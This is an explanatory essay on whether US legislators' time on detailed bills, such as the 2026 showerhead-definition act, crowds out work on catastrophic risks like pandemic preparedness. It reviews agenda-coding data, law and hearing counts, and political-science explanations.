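# How legislators divide their attention between detailed legislation and long-term catastrophic risk

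## What does it mean to weigh detailed lawmaking against catastrophic risk?

Legislatures have limited time to pass laws, approve public spending and oversee governments. A long-standing complaint is that lawmakers spend that time on the details of legislation and don't address pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and catastrophic failures of artificial intelligence until something has already gone wrong. The complaint concerns both a legislature's agenda, meaning the matters it is working on at a given time, and the attention each matter receives, meaning its share of the legislature's time (hearings, questions, speeches, bills, votes).

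Two bills in the US House of Representatives illustrate the choice between detailed lawmaking and catastrophic risk. On 7 January 2026 the House debated the SHOWER Act, which rewrites the legal definition of a showerhead, and it passed the bill six days later. Frank Pallone, who led the case against it, protested that this was the first bill Republicans had brought to the floor that year, according to the Congressional Record (2026), the official transcript. The committee that handles this subject, Energy and Commerce, also handles the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, a 2006 law on preparing for epidemics and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The committee had received a bill to renew that law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Preparing for All Hazards and Pathogens Reauthorization Act* (2023), two and a half years before the showerhead debate. Many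 of the law's provisions lapsed in September 2023, and two members introduced a new renewal bill only on 24 November 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026).

The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because preparedness did get some attention, though not enough to produce a finished renewal. Committees in both chambers passed renewals in the 2023–24 Congress, and negotiators added renewal text to a funding bill in December 2024 but later dropped it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025). Most of what lapsed was formal permission to spend, and Congress kept funding several of the programmes anyway. It also temporarily extended some other provisions.

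### How a matter reaches a vote and a budget

The showerhead bill is a good example because its path was short and the official status record at GovInfo (2025) gives times to the second. Representative Russell Fry introduced it on 22 July 2025, and it went the same day to Energy and Commerce and on to that committee's energy subcommittee. A hearing on appliance and building policies followed on 16 September, according to the tracking site PolicySoup's *H.R. 4593 (119th) Congressional Activities*. The bill then went to markup, where members amend a text and vote on it. The subcommittee approved it 17 to 14 in November, and the full committee approved it 28 to 20 in December.

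A bill that clears committee still needs time on the floor. In the House, the Rules Committee usually provides it by drafting a resolution that sets the length of debate and which amendments members may offer. The resolution for the showerhead bill allowed no amendments and one hour of debate, of which members used 48 minutes. The Congressional Record's *Saving Homeowners from Overregulation with Exceptional Rinsing Act* (2026) shows that on 13 January members rejected a motion to send the bill back to committee, 209 to 215, and passed it, 226 to 197. The Senate then referred the bill to a Senate committee, and in late March GovInfo still listed no further step. To become law, the bill would need the Senate's agreement and, normally, the president's signature.

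An authorisation sets up a programme or permits spending on it, but a separate appropriation provides the money, which is how preparedness grants could continue after their authorisation lapsed. Appropriators work line by line. In its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, written for the 2027 budget, the Senate Appropriations Committee treats every item with its own dollar amount as a separate "program, project, and activity", and it expects agencies to submit a request and a detailed justification when they want to move money between items. The amount for a vaccine stockpile is therefore a detailed decision inside a very large bill.

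In the House, the majority party mostly decides what comes up, through its leaders, its committee chairs and its control of the Rules Committee. The resolution that scheduled the showerhead bill also gave a single hour to a package of spending bills worth $78 billion, $58 billion and $38 billion, according to the Congressional Record (2026) for that day. Jim McGovern, speaking for the minority, objected to the whole choice of business, but he could do little more than object. A majority of members can bypass the leadership and force a bill to the floor with a discharge petition. Democrats and a few Republicans had just used one to get a vote on health-insurance tax credits. These petitions take a lot of work, and members tend to save them for matters on which many people already want quick action. In many parliamentary systems, the government sets most of the timetable.

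Legislators have little time for each measure. Between January and August 2026, the House sat for 377 hours and 45 minutes while its members introduced 3,921 measures, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). That averages less than six minutes per measure. Floor time understates what a legislature can handle because committees do much of their work outside those hours, but the same members have to staff the committees. Legislatures also lose time when they fail to finish compulsory business. A government shutdown cancelled 23 of the 131 House days scheduled for 2025, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.

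The showerhead bill's debate and votes took about an hour, or roughly a quarter of one per cent of the House's floor time over the eight months. This excludes committee work and the debate on the scheduling resolution, which covered three bills. One such bill takes little floor time, so if detailed legislation displaces other work, it does so through the number of bills.

### Detailed, trivial and short-term

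Granular legislation is lawmaking that settles specific, narrow matters in detail, whether trivial or important. People who complain about it often run together three different properties. "Detailed" describes how closely a text regulates its subject. "Trivial" describes how little depends on the outcome. "Short-term" is about when the benefits arrive. The properties come apart in ordinary cases:

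| Matter | Detailed? | What is at stake | When the benefit arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety rule | Very | Possibly a whole region | Over decades, as accidents that never happen |
| Naming a post office | No, a sentence will do | Almost nothing | At once |
| Letting clergy rejoin Social Security | Yes | A good deal, for a few people | In retirement |
| Cash aid after an earthquake | Not necessarily | A great deal | At once |
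| Renewing pandemic preparedness law | Very | Possibly millions of lives | At an unknown date |

A reactor safety rule may run to hundreds of pages on valves and backup power, and those details are how it prevents a catastrophe, whereas a bill to name a post office is simply minor. Titles are a poor guide to whether a measure affects catastrophic risk. On the day of the showerhead debate, the Congressional Record (2026) listed the agency rules that had just arrived in Congress, including one on backfilling and grading at surface mines and another on the leverage ratio of US banks classed as globally systemically important. The two titles are equally dull, but the bank rule affects how much loss a giant bank can absorb before it fails, and therefore the odds of a financial crisis.

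Legislators can disagree about whether a matter is trivial. Brett Guthrie, who managed the showerhead bill, told the House that the previous administration's energy standards for appliances and equipment carried more than $60 billion in costs. Pallone answered that conservation standards had cut utility bills by $576 in 2024 alone. Neither figure covers only showerheads, so neither shows how much this bill mattered. The bill also contained little detail. It replaced one definition, which Guthrie said ran to 13,000 words, with a reference to an engineering standard, and gave the energy secretary 180 days to adjust the rules.

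The preparedness law, the catastrophic-risk side of the opening contrast, is far more detailed, with grant programmes, a national stockpile, drug-development powers, laboratory networks and advisory committees. Catherine Murphy (2026), in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, written for the association of state health officials, gives the bill's size as one reason for its slow progress. A legislature that stopped doing detailed work would lose much of its ability to prevent disasters.

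Short-term is a different charge again. Political short-termism means choosing smaller benefits now over larger net benefits later for political reasons. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, uses "presentism" for a narrower fault, a bias in the laws towards present over future generations, and traces it to four sources:

- People prefer the near to the distant, and responsive governments pass that preference on.
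- Democratic theory treats those whom a law affects as its best judges, and only living citizens can give a judgement.
- Officials hold power for limited terms and want results within them.
- Older citizens, who are numerous, win favourable treatment at the expense of the young.

MacKenzie, Setälä and Kyllönen (2025), in *Democratic Institutions and Future Generations*, write that there is some empirical support for the suspicion that short electoral cycles bias democracies toward the short term, but that the bias doesn't affect all democracies equally.

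Thompson distinguishes presentism from short-sightedness, in which people sacrifice their own later interests. He calls short-sightedness more a failure of prudence than of morality. The distinction affects how politicians can argue for preparing for catastrophes. A severe pandemic ten years from now would strike most of today's voters, so a politician can argue that preparing is in their own interest. That argument covers only part of the loss from human extinction, because much of it falls on people who would never be born. Thompson also sees a benefit in presentism, because a government that attends to actual citizens is less likely to sacrifice a generation to some distant ideal. Time spent on a living constituent's small problem is therefore not necessarily wasted.

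### Catastrophic risk and the money to reduce it

Congress defined global catastrophic risk and existential risk in a 2022 law, now in Title 6 (*Domestic Security*) of the U.S. Code. Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events severe enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, and existential risk is the potential for human extinction. Many scholars define existential risk more broadly to include a permanent loss of humanity's potential, for example through a collapse from which survivors could never recover. Among the threats the law lists are nuclear war, worldwide pandemics, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, climate change that is sudden and severe, and dangers from new technologies.

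The same statute defines a "catastrophic incident" much more loosely, as a disaster with extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an area, so a bad hurricane could qualify. This matters when counting what legislatures do, because a great deal of "disaster" or "catastrophe" legislation concerns regional events. Preparedness law can address both regional and global events, since the same hospital grants may help with a local outbreak and with a global pandemic.

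Analysts compare rare disasters with common nuisances using expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cost $10 trillion. Its expected loss is $100 billion a year, even though it would not happen in most years.

A risk budget is the public money assigned to reducing a given risk. (Engineers and investors also use the phrase for a ceiling on the total risk they will tolerate. A bigger budget in that sense means more danger.) It's tempting to set the risk budget beside the expected loss and call any large gap neglect. That is too quick, because what matters is how much loss the spending removes. On a simple reckoning, a programme is worth its annual cost C if

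(p₀ − p₁) × D > C

where p₀ and p₁ are the yearly probabilities without and with the programme, and D is the damage. If a programme lowers the chance in the example from 1% to 0.9%, it removes $10 billion of expected loss a year. It is a bargain at $2 billion and a waste at $20 billion, even though $20 billion is only a fifth of the expected loss. If a programme softens the damage instead of lowering the odds, the loss it removes is the yearly probability times the fall in damage, and that is the figure to set against C. Extinction strains the method, since nobody has an agreed figure for D.

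Prevention covers money or rules before a disaster that make it less likely or less harmful, including preparedness such as stockpiles and trained hospital staff. Relief is aid and rebuilding afterwards. The two overlap slightly. For example, emergency money for COVID-19 paid for an outbreak-forecasting programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such a programme also helps prepare for the next epidemic.

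### Four claims inside one complaint

The common complaint contains four claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Granular legislation takes most of a legislature's time.
2. Catastrophic risk gets less attention and money than its expected loss warrants.
3. The time spent on detail causes the neglect of catastrophic risk.
4. Institutions can correct the neglect.

The claim about time can be tested by counting, but the result depends on what researchers count and how they classify it. The showerhead bill and $174 billion of appropriations looked equal on 7 January when measured by floor hours. A bill renewing preparedness programs belongs under both "detail" and "catastrophe", so a coding scheme that allows only one category will bias the result.

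Judging neglect, in the second claim, requires a standard for how much attention a risk should get as well as a measure of how much it gets. Someone could agree that detailed legislation takes up most of legislators' time and still think that a particular risk gets about the right amount of attention, perhaps because no known programme would reduce it much. Asteroids and supervolcanoes may differ a lot in this respect, since a spacecraft might deflect an asteroid but nobody knows how to stop a supereruption.

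The opening contrast gives least support to the causal claim it suggests, that detailed lawmaking crowds out work on catastrophic risk. In January 2024, Axios (2024) attributed the stalled renewal to disagreements over issues such as drug shortages, combined with rolling deadlines for funding the government. Murphy also mentions competition from government funding, and reports that Congress dropped the renewal in December 2024 after the incoming president's transition team objected to the size and scope of the wider package. Both accounts include some crowding out, but by budgets rather than by detailed legislation. More floor time would not have resolved the dispute over drug shortages. It is also unclear whether that time would have gone to pandemics, since the alternatives that McGovern and Pallone pressed in the showerhead debates were mainly health premiums, rents, food prices and electricity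 bills. One case can't settle the general question. Better evidence would show whether attention to catastrophic risk rises when routine work falls, with party control and recent disasters held constant.

The claim that new institutions would help doesn't depend on the claim that detailed work causes legislators to neglect catastrophic risk. An independent risk office or a reserved slot for hearings might help even if the neglect comes from voters or party conflict, and it might fail even if detailed work is the cause. Testing whether an institution helped requires comparing budgets, rules or votes after it appeared with what would probably have happened without it. That comparison is difficult because governments often create such bodies just after a disaster, when attention and spending would have risen anyway.

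## What do legislatures spend their time on?

Official records rarely show how much time a legislature gives to each subject, so political scientists count hearings, bills, questions, votes or laws instead. They label each one from a given period by subject and compare the totals. The best-known effort is the Comparative Agendas Project, a network of research teams that apply one list of topics to legislatures and governments in many countries. It grew out of American work by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who had used congressional hearings and a magazine index to trace attention to nine issues, including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, according to Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson's *Studying Policy Dynamics*. The US branch, the Policy Agendas Project, now covers hearings since 1946 and laws since 1948.

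### How researchers code a hearing

*CAP Topics* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025) divides public policy into 21 major topics, such as health and defence, and 220 subtopics. Coders give each item one code based on its main subject, ignoring the group a policy serves and the tool it uses. Under the Policy Agendas Project's *Topics Codebook* (2019), a hearing on mental-health programmes for returning veterans goes under mental health, and a change to the tax deduction for home mortgages goes under mortgages.

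The September 2025 hearing on appliance and building policies that preceded the showerhead bill was mainly about energy efficiency, so a coder would probably assign it major topic 8, energy, and subtopic 807, conservation, which includes efficiency in homes. The entry would also record the committee, the date and the number of days and sessions. *Congressional Hearings Data Codebook* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2023) describes separate columns for whether a hearing considered a named bill, an appropriation, a new agency or a new programme. There is no column for the hearing's length in hours, how many members attended or how detailed the discussion was.

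The preparedness law is harder to classify. The US coding rules put hearings on protection against bioterrorism under public health and disease prevention (code 331) when they are about public health. A hearing on renewing the law would most likely go there too, alongside cancer screening, dental services and adult obesity. The annual bill that pays for the vaccine stockpile also funds labour, health and education. Coders put spending bills that span several major topics under general government operations, so the bill's code would not show that it funds a stockpile.

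New coders train until they agree with earlier coders on about 95% of major topics and 75% of subtopics. Two people then code most items independently, and a third settles any dispute they can't resolve. Totals for a major topic such as health are therefore more reliable than totals for one of its subtopics. This is a problem for measuring attention to catastrophic risks, which fall at the subtopic level or below.

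Researchers apply the scheme to several kinds of record, and each gives a different picture of a legislature's work:

| Record | What a count captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | Subjects on which committees took evidence | Hours, attendance, closed sessions |
| Bills | What members chose to propose | Whether anyone worked on the bill afterwards |
| Questions to ministers | What members want the government to answer for, often at short notice | Work on legislation |
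| Recorded votes | Matters on which members voted by name | Business that passes without a recorded vote |
| Laws | What both chambers managed to finish | Failed work, and how much each law does |

The choice of record, such as bills introduced or laws passed, can greatly change which subject seems to get the most attention. Members of the current US Congress had introduced 17,500 bills by 2 December 2026, according to USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026). More than 87% never got out of committee and about 0.9% became law. Health was the largest subject among the bills, at 11.4%, but public lands and natural resources was the largest among the 149 laws, at 20.8%. These figures use the Congressional Research Service's own categories, which also assign only one subject to each bill.

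Counting votes also exaggerates legislative activity because one act can receive several votes. Incumbent's *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress* (2026) lists six recorded votes on an affordability and jobs act that the president signed on 3 December. That act would appear six times in a dataset of votes and once in a dataset of laws.

None of these measures captures how detailed the work is. Topic codes describe what a bill is about, so a sweeping reform of energy efficiency would get the same code as a new definition of a showerhead.

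### Fewer laws, and longer ones

The closest thing to a count of trivial laws is the Pew Research Center's count of ceremonial ones. Congress enacted 442 public laws in its 2017–19 term, and Pew classed 69% of them as substantive in *A productivity scorecard for the 115th Congress*. The rest named things, awarded medals, authorised commemorative coins and so on. About a quarter of all the laws (109) renamed post offices, courthouses and similar buildings.

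Pew Research Center uses a deliberately generous test for a substantive law. A law qualifies if it spends any public money, or even if it only corrects a typographical error that had made an earlier law unclear. The 31% of laws classed as ceremonial is therefore a minimum for the share with little at stake. This figure doesn't measure how much time legislators spend on such laws, since a bill to name a post office usually passes with little or no debate.

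Congress has long passed ceremonial laws. The 1989–91 Congress enacted 650 laws, but only 63% were substantive, because members were still creating observances such as National Tap Dance Day. Congress largely stopped doing this in the mid-1990s.

Since then the number of laws has fallen sharply. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?*, using Brookings Institution figures, gives an average of about 828 laws per two-year Congress in the 1950s and 355 over the five full Congresses before the 118th. The 118th Congress (2023 to the start of 2025) finished with 274. *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (DeSilver, 2026) counted 121 laws by mid-October 2026. The total has risen since, and the act signed on 3 December was Public Law 119-155.

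Congress is passing fewer substantive laws, not just fewer ceremonial ones, according to Pew figures reported in *Congress has passed second-fewest laws in four decades at this point* (2026). Between 1987 and 2009, Congresses had passed an average of 306 substantive laws by the pre-election break. The current Congress had passed 109 by the same point, plus 12 ceremonial laws. A fifth of these 121 laws only cancelled existing measures: 23 overturned Biden administration regulations and one voided a local law of Washington, D.C.

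Only about 10% of this term's laws so far are ceremonial, but that share will probably rise before the term ends in January. Congress tends to clear minor business in the weeks between an election and the arrival of new members. Of the previous term's 274 laws, 168 were enacted in that period. The National Archives' *118th Congress*, the official list for 2024, shows that 44 of the last 144 laws of that term named post offices.

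While the number of laws fell, many of the remaining ones grew. Page totals from Roll Call and the National Archives show how little the two measures have to do with each other:

| Period | Laws | Pages | Pages per law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115th Congress (2017–19) | 442 | 7,872 | 18 |
| 116th Congress (2019–21) | 344 | 8,432 | 25 |
| 117th Congress (2021–23) | 362 | 8,742 | 24 |
| 118th Congress, second year only | 240 | 3,236 | 13 |

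The 117th Congress produced more pages of legislation than any other since at least 1947. Roll Call attributes part of that output, and part of the 116th's, to emergency spending on COVID-19. A large catastrophe therefore adds to the page count, but mostly after it has begun.

What seems to fill the agenda depends on whether one counts laws or pages. The 44 post-office laws from the end of 2024 make up 18% of that year's laws but, at one page each, only 1.4% of its pages. The annual defence act was one of 240 laws but took up 794 pages, almost a quarter of the total. Length is also a weak guide to importance, since the Drought Preparedness Act, like the post-office laws, fitted on one page.

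Datasets that give each law a single topic code also obscure what very long laws contain. Congress defined global catastrophic and existential risk in 2022 as part of that year's defence act, which ran to 1,772 pages. Such a dataset lists the whole act under defence, including the main US statute on catastrophic risk, which is a small part of it.

Some observers think the decline in lawmaking is mostly an illusion. The Fulcrum's opinion piece *Congress's productive 2025* (2025) cites 1,976 pages of new law in a single year, though that is well below the pace of the three Congresses before the 118th, which averaged around 4,000. The view has some merit, and The Conversation's *Is this the least productive Congress ever?* makes the related point that raw totals count a commemorative coin and the Affordable Care Act equally.

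A legislature can also be busy without passing laws. According to WRTV's *Congress wrapped*, the US Senate took 659 votes in 2025, which the majority leader's office called the most in modern history, and confirmed 417 of the president's nominees. Pew's counts leave out confirmations, oversight and help for constituents. Estimating how much time legislators spend on detailed legislation would first require knowing how much they spend on legislation overall.

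### What committees do in hearings

Committee hearings are probably a better guide to attention than laws, because committees hold them whether or not a bill advances. In *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity*, Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020) examined 21,830 hearings from 1971 to 2010, more than a third of all congressional committee hearings in that period. They used topic codes from the Policy Agendas Project and added two codes of their own, based on published summaries of the testimony.

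Hearings were coded for purpose and stance. The purpose could be to explore a problem and whether it needed action, to check how an existing policy was working, or to weigh a proposed solution, such as a bill or a draft regulation. The stance was "positional" if all the evidence came from one side, and "exploratory" if witnesses presented more than one side or gave analysis without opinion. A hearing counted as exploratory even if only one witness differed from the others.

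On average, 44% of hearings dealt with a proposed solution and 69% were exploratory, with eleven witnesses at each. The averages conceal large differences between subjects:

| Topic | Hearings in the sample | On a proposed solution | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 2,873 | 47% | 81% |
| Public lands and water | 1,562 | 61% | 70% |
| Health | 1,476 | 30% | 65% |
| International affairs | 584 | 21% | 73% |
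| Science and technology | 309 | 31% | 71% |

The 44% figure is only limited evidence against the complaint about detailed lawmaking. If most hearings weren't about a proposed law or rule, committees weren't spending their public sessions mainly on the wording of bills. But a hearing on how an agency runs a programme can also be extremely detailed, and the purpose code doesn't measure detail. Hearing records also omit most of the business meetings, such as markups, at which committees settle their own decisions, so the most detailed committee work falls largely outside the data.

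Lewallen and colleagues found that the number of witnesses per hearing fell over time in 16 of the 19 topics they tracked, and the share of hearings on proposed solutions fell in 12. Science and technology had the steepest drop in that share, about four percentage points with each new Congress, although its hearings also became more exploratory. Hearings became more one-sided in five topics, with social welfare changing most. Health hearings declined on all three measures, and by 2009–10 only 12% of them concerned a proposed solution.

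They interpret the combination as a loss of capacity. As members learn less about specific proposals in committee, they rely more on party leaders to tell them what a bill would do. They concede that the fall in solution hearings is not necessarily bad by itself, because Congress also has to watch for emerging problems and oversee the executive. This matters for catastrophic risks because a hearing on a threat that nobody has yet drafted a bill about would count as a problem hearing, so a shift away from solutions could leave more room for such threats. The published results are broken down only by major topic, so they can't show whether committees spent more time on those threats.

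The sample is also limited because the researchers gathered hearings committee by committee, so the number under each topic partly reflects which committees they chose. Defence's 13% is therefore not an estimate of its share of all hearings.

### Where catastrophic risks go in the data

In a study for the US government, RAND (2024) examined six threats that could cause a global catastrophe. None has a code to itself in the Comparative Agendas list, and there is no code for catastrophic risk in general. Climate change and nuclear weapons appear by name in the descriptions of subtopics. The other placements below are the closest fit:

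| Threat | Likely subtopic | What else belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1605, nuclear arms | Proliferation, modernising equipment |
| Severe pandemics | 331, disease prevention | Treatment of specific diseases, health promotion |
| Sudden climate change | 705, air pollution | Ordinary air pollution and noise |
| Asteroids and comets | 1701, space | Space exploration, military use of space |
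| Artificial intelligence | 1709, computers | The computer industry, the internet, cyber security |
| Supervolcanoes | 1523, disaster relief, or 1708, weather forecasting | Flood insurance, ocean science, geological surveys |

Adding up these subtopics would greatly overstate attention to catastrophe, since most of their content is routine. It would also miss some relevant work, because one threat can fall under several headings. In the US scheme, the health effects of a nuclear attack come under "other" health issues, terrorist attacks on crops under animal and crop disease, and broad questions of homeland security under civil defence.

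When an item divides equally between two major topics, coders assign it to the topic with the lower number. A hearing that gave equal time to pandemics and nuclear war would be coded as disease prevention, and the data would not show the nuclear half. The codebook describes this rule as arbitrary and rarely used, so it can't distort the totals much. But hearings on catastrophic risk in general are the kind it would affect, because they cut across topics by design.

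The record may miss some attention to nuclear war because of secrecy. The hearings codebook estimates that 5,000 to 10,000 hearings from the later part of the record may be missing because they remain unpublished, and defence is among the topics with the most unpublished hearings. The gap is probably less serious than it appears, because most of the unpublished House hearings on defence were about war reparations, military land and personnel.

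Hearing counts for a broad topic can sometimes set an upper limit on the share of hearings about a specific risk. In the sample that Lewallen and colleagues used, 309 of 21,830 hearings (1.4%) were on science and technology. That category includes everything on space and computers, so the hearings on asteroids and AI within it made up at most 1.4% of the sample, and almost certainly a small fraction of that. This limit applies only to the committees and years in the sample. For nuclear war, the same method gives a limit of 13%, the share for all defence hearings, which is too high to be useful.

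### Counting mentions of existential risk

Researchers can also search the records for words instead of using topic codes. In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) report searching the UN Digital Library, a very large collection of documents, for discussion of existential risks. They found 97 mentions, of which 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. There were few mentions of other existential risks or of existential risks as a category. Boyd and Wilson take this to imply that the threats receive inadequate attention.

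The figures suggest that when the UN discusses threats to human survival, it mostly discusses nuclear war, but they don't establish that its attention is inadequate. A mention could be one sentence or the subject of an entire document, and a count of mentions doesn't show how much attention would be enough. The UN also can't stand in for national legislatures, which pass budgets and domestic laws. Arms control has been part of the UN's work from the start, so a heavy emphasis on nuclear war is roughly what one would expect, while a health committee's records might show a very different emphasis.

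Vocabulary also makes attention to these risks hard to measure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, more than half a century after the UN was founded. During the Cold War, many diplomats and legislators discussed the end of civilisation at length without using it. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* says that COVID-19, wildfires and renewed fear of nuclear war have raised awareness of global catastrophic risk, though perhaps not of that term.

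Researchers who want to find everything on the subject therefore don't rely on the phrase. CSER, a research centre at Cambridge that studies existential risk, keeps a bibliography that includes publications that use neither standard term if they concern a risk that is global and catastrophic. It sets the threshold for a catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths. A parliamentary study could do the same, but someone would have to read the passages and decide which ones qualify.

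Searches also produce false matches. In the US codebook's chapter on health, "catastrophic" refers to very high medical bills under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, so a search of congressional hearings for that word would pick up decades of debate about insurance.

Changes in wording over time can look like changes in concern. Carbon Brief's *The UK politicians who talk the most about climate change* searched Hansard, the official report of debates in the UK Parliament, which goes back more than two centuries. It traced when "greenhouse effect" and "climate change" first appeared, and found that "climate crisis" had come into use more recently. Searching only for "climate crisis" would have dated the start of parliamentary concern far too late. Something similar could happen with existential risk. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler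 and colleagues, 2025) finds that the academic literature has grown considerably over the past two decades, so politicians may now be adopting its terms for dangers they already discussed.

Keyword counts are most useful when a subject has a distinctive name that stays the same. AI fits this description better than existential risk does, although a speech that mentions "AI" may be about schoolwork or jobs rather than catastrophic risk. If the search terms stay the same, a rise in matches within one legislature's records is reasonable evidence of rising attention. Comparisons between threats are much less reliable, because nuclear war has had an obvious name since 1945 and engineered pandemics have not.

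None of these datasets gives the share of legislative time spent on catastrophic risk. A researcher could estimate it for US hearings by starting with the subtopics in the table above, reading the summary of each hearing, and keeping those about a global threat. The researcher could then roughly weight each hearing by the number of days it lasted. The result would depend largely on whether work on ordinary outbreaks counts, and on how to treat a day-long hearing on NASA's budget in which members spend ten minutes on asteroids. Counting the whole day would greatly overstate the time spent on asteroids, but those ten minutes would not appear in the existing data at all.

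## Why does detailed work fill the agenda, and does it displace work on catastrophes?

Explanations of what legislators work on usually start with re-election. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew described "credit claiming", in which members of Congress try to convince voters that they personally got the government to do something voters wanted. It works best for small benefits that go to a particular place or group, such as money for a bridge or a tax break for a local industry, because a member can more plausibly claim responsibility for these than for a national law that needed hundreds of other votes.

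Averting a catastrophe is about the worst case for this strategy, because everybody shares the benefit and success means that nothing happens. Members also have plenty of other work to advertise. Hunt and Miler (2023) argue that to stay in office, legislators must publicise their advocacy and district-focused work as well as their bills.

Credit claiming explains only part of the detailed work. It accounts for local and visible provisions, but a technical definition in a banking rule earns a member no more credit than an asteroid survey does. It also explains what members propose better than what passes, since most bills never leave committee. And some work on catastrophes does offer credit, because each hospital grant in a preparedness bill goes to some member's district.

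### Business that legislators can't easily refuse

Jack Walker, in a 1977 study of the US Senate, argued that senators have little choice over most of their agenda. Adler and Wilkerson's *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2013) builds on his idea of a spectrum from required to chosen business. Annual spending bills and programmes with expiring legal authority are at the required end. Crises such as the September 11 attacks or a massive oil spill are also hard to avoid, because ignoring them would be politically damaging. Senators can use the remaining time for problems they choose themselves. A bill about a catastrophe that hasn't happened usually has to compete for that time.

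Congress creates much of its compulsory business by passing laws that expire. A permanent law stays in force if nobody revises it, but there may be no policy at all if nobody renews a temporary one. Adler and Wilkerson think this serves a purpose, because the deadline makes the subject likely to come up again and so gives members a reason to study how a programme is working and negotiate changes. Most major programmes expire every four, five or six years, according to *Congress works better than many think, new research shows* (2012), a university press release about the book.

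Adler and Wilkerson tested the idea with an archive of more than 400,000 bills introduced since 1947 and a database of expiring provisions covering two decades. Compulsory issues made up a growing share of the agenda as bills moved through the process. Expiring provisions and public concern predicted when Congress would change policy, while changes in party control did not. Congress was less successful at reforming immigration and energy policy, which had no regular renewal schedule.

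At the start of 2026, for example, members of Congress returned to Washington with a few weeks to avoid another shutdown, and with farm, water and highway bills also waiting (Picon, Brugger and colleagues, 2026, *Spending, permitting, highway bill*).

But an expiry date forces legislators to act only if people feel the effects of the lapse. Enhanced health-insurance subsidies ran out at the end of 2025, sharply raising premiums for many people. Four Republicans had already signed the Democratic petition to force a vote on extending them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Four legislative priorities waiting for House members in 2026*. Much of the pandemic preparedness law also lapsed, but this didn't raise anyone's bills, and Congress still hasn't renewed it.

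Parties also have more choice over the agenda than the word "compulsory" suggests. Fagan compared the space that party platforms gave to 20 major topics with later activity in Congress, and concluded that parties keep their agenda promises in roll-call votes just after an election. Cox and McCubbins argue in *Setting the Agenda* that the majority party in the House controls nearly every stage of the process in order to keep bills it dislikes off the floor. Adler and Wilkerson point out that about 80% of the bills the House passed in the modern era had majority support in both parties. That is good evidence that lawmakers often cooperate, but it reveals little about blocking, since blocked bills never got a vote.

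Majorities also tend to go back to subjects they know. Party leaders can't be sure how much a bill will hurt them politically or how voters will react, but they can guess better in an area where they have recently legislated. Ryan (2018), in *Constructing Congressional Activity*, tested this with error-correction models, which separate short-run movements in a series from the long-run level it tends to return to. He found that passing legislation led to more lawmaking in the same area later, even when the bills were important and might have been expected to settle the subject for a while.

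Some of that pattern may come from expiry dates, since a five-year law more or less guarantees another bill. Whatever the cause, the pattern makes the first law on a new threat the hardest to pass. Once Congress has passed one, the same pattern should help later bills on that threat.

### Provisions that few people watch

Detailed work may also fill the agenda because organised interests ask for it and hardly anyone else pays attention to it. Pepper Culpepper, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), argued that business groups do best on subjects that voters mostly ignore, because the groups' expertise then counts for more and politicians risk little by agreeing with them.

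Most lawmaking gets little public attention. *Lawmaking and News Making* (Van Aelst, Melenhorst and colleagues, 2015) examined newspaper coverage of 603 Dutch laws introduced between 2006 and 2011. Only one in five received any coverage while parliament was considering it, and no more than one in ten received a substantial amount. The press largely ignored laws that were part of the budget cycle. Lobby groups, by contrast, employ people to read these texts.

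Interest groups may also influence what members talk about. *The Power of Economic Interests* argues that groups value a speech about their problems as an informative sign of support, because a legislator has to give something up to make it.

In *Frankenstein's bills*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kellogg (2026) looked for quiet provisions inside larger laws. Kellogg split enacted US, French and EU laws into about 1.08 million sections and scored each section from 0 to 1 on two measures. The first score is higher when the section is a smaller part of its law, and the second is higher when its vocabulary differs more from that of the law's title. Kellogg then compared the scores with lobbying spending in each policy area and with how important the public considered that area.

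More lobbying was associated with more divergence from the title, but only on subjects that got little or moderate public attention, as the theory of quiet politics predicts. When lobbying increased by one standard deviation, the divergence score rose by 0.020 on low-attention subjects, 0.012 on those with average attention, and 0.005 on high-attention subjects. The last figure is too small to distinguish from zero.

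But the effects are small and the measure is crude. A routine clause about when a law takes effect may share no words with the title, so it would score as highly as a hidden favour. Kellogg acknowledges that the scores measure how disjointed a law is but can't show why legislators wrote it that way. Divided government was associated with a 0.108 rise in divergence, much more than lobbying was. This suggests a lot of disjointed lawmaking comes from ordinary bargaining, in which each side adds something to get a deal.

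Little-noticed provisions in larger bills can increase the risk of a disaster. Kellogg's main example is the Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act of 1999, a widely debated US banking law that also contained little-noticed provisions weakening oversight of derivatives. The following year, Congress passed a law that exempted derivatives from oversight much more broadly, as part of an omnibus spending act. But adding provisions to a larger bill also helped efforts to address catastrophic risk in 2022, when Congress put its definitions of global catastrophic and existential risk into the annual defence act. If legislators could pass only bills on a single subject, those definitions might not have become law.

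### Who writes the detail, and who checks it

Legislators can write detailed rules themselves or set a goal and leave an agency to work out the rules. To study when they choose each approach, John Huber and Charles Shipan, in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), compared the length of Medicaid (public health insurance) laws across US states and of labour laws across parliamentary democracies. In their account, legislators write more specific laws when they disagree with the officials who will carry them out and have the capacity to draft such laws. They have less need for specific laws when courts or other institutions will constrain the officials.

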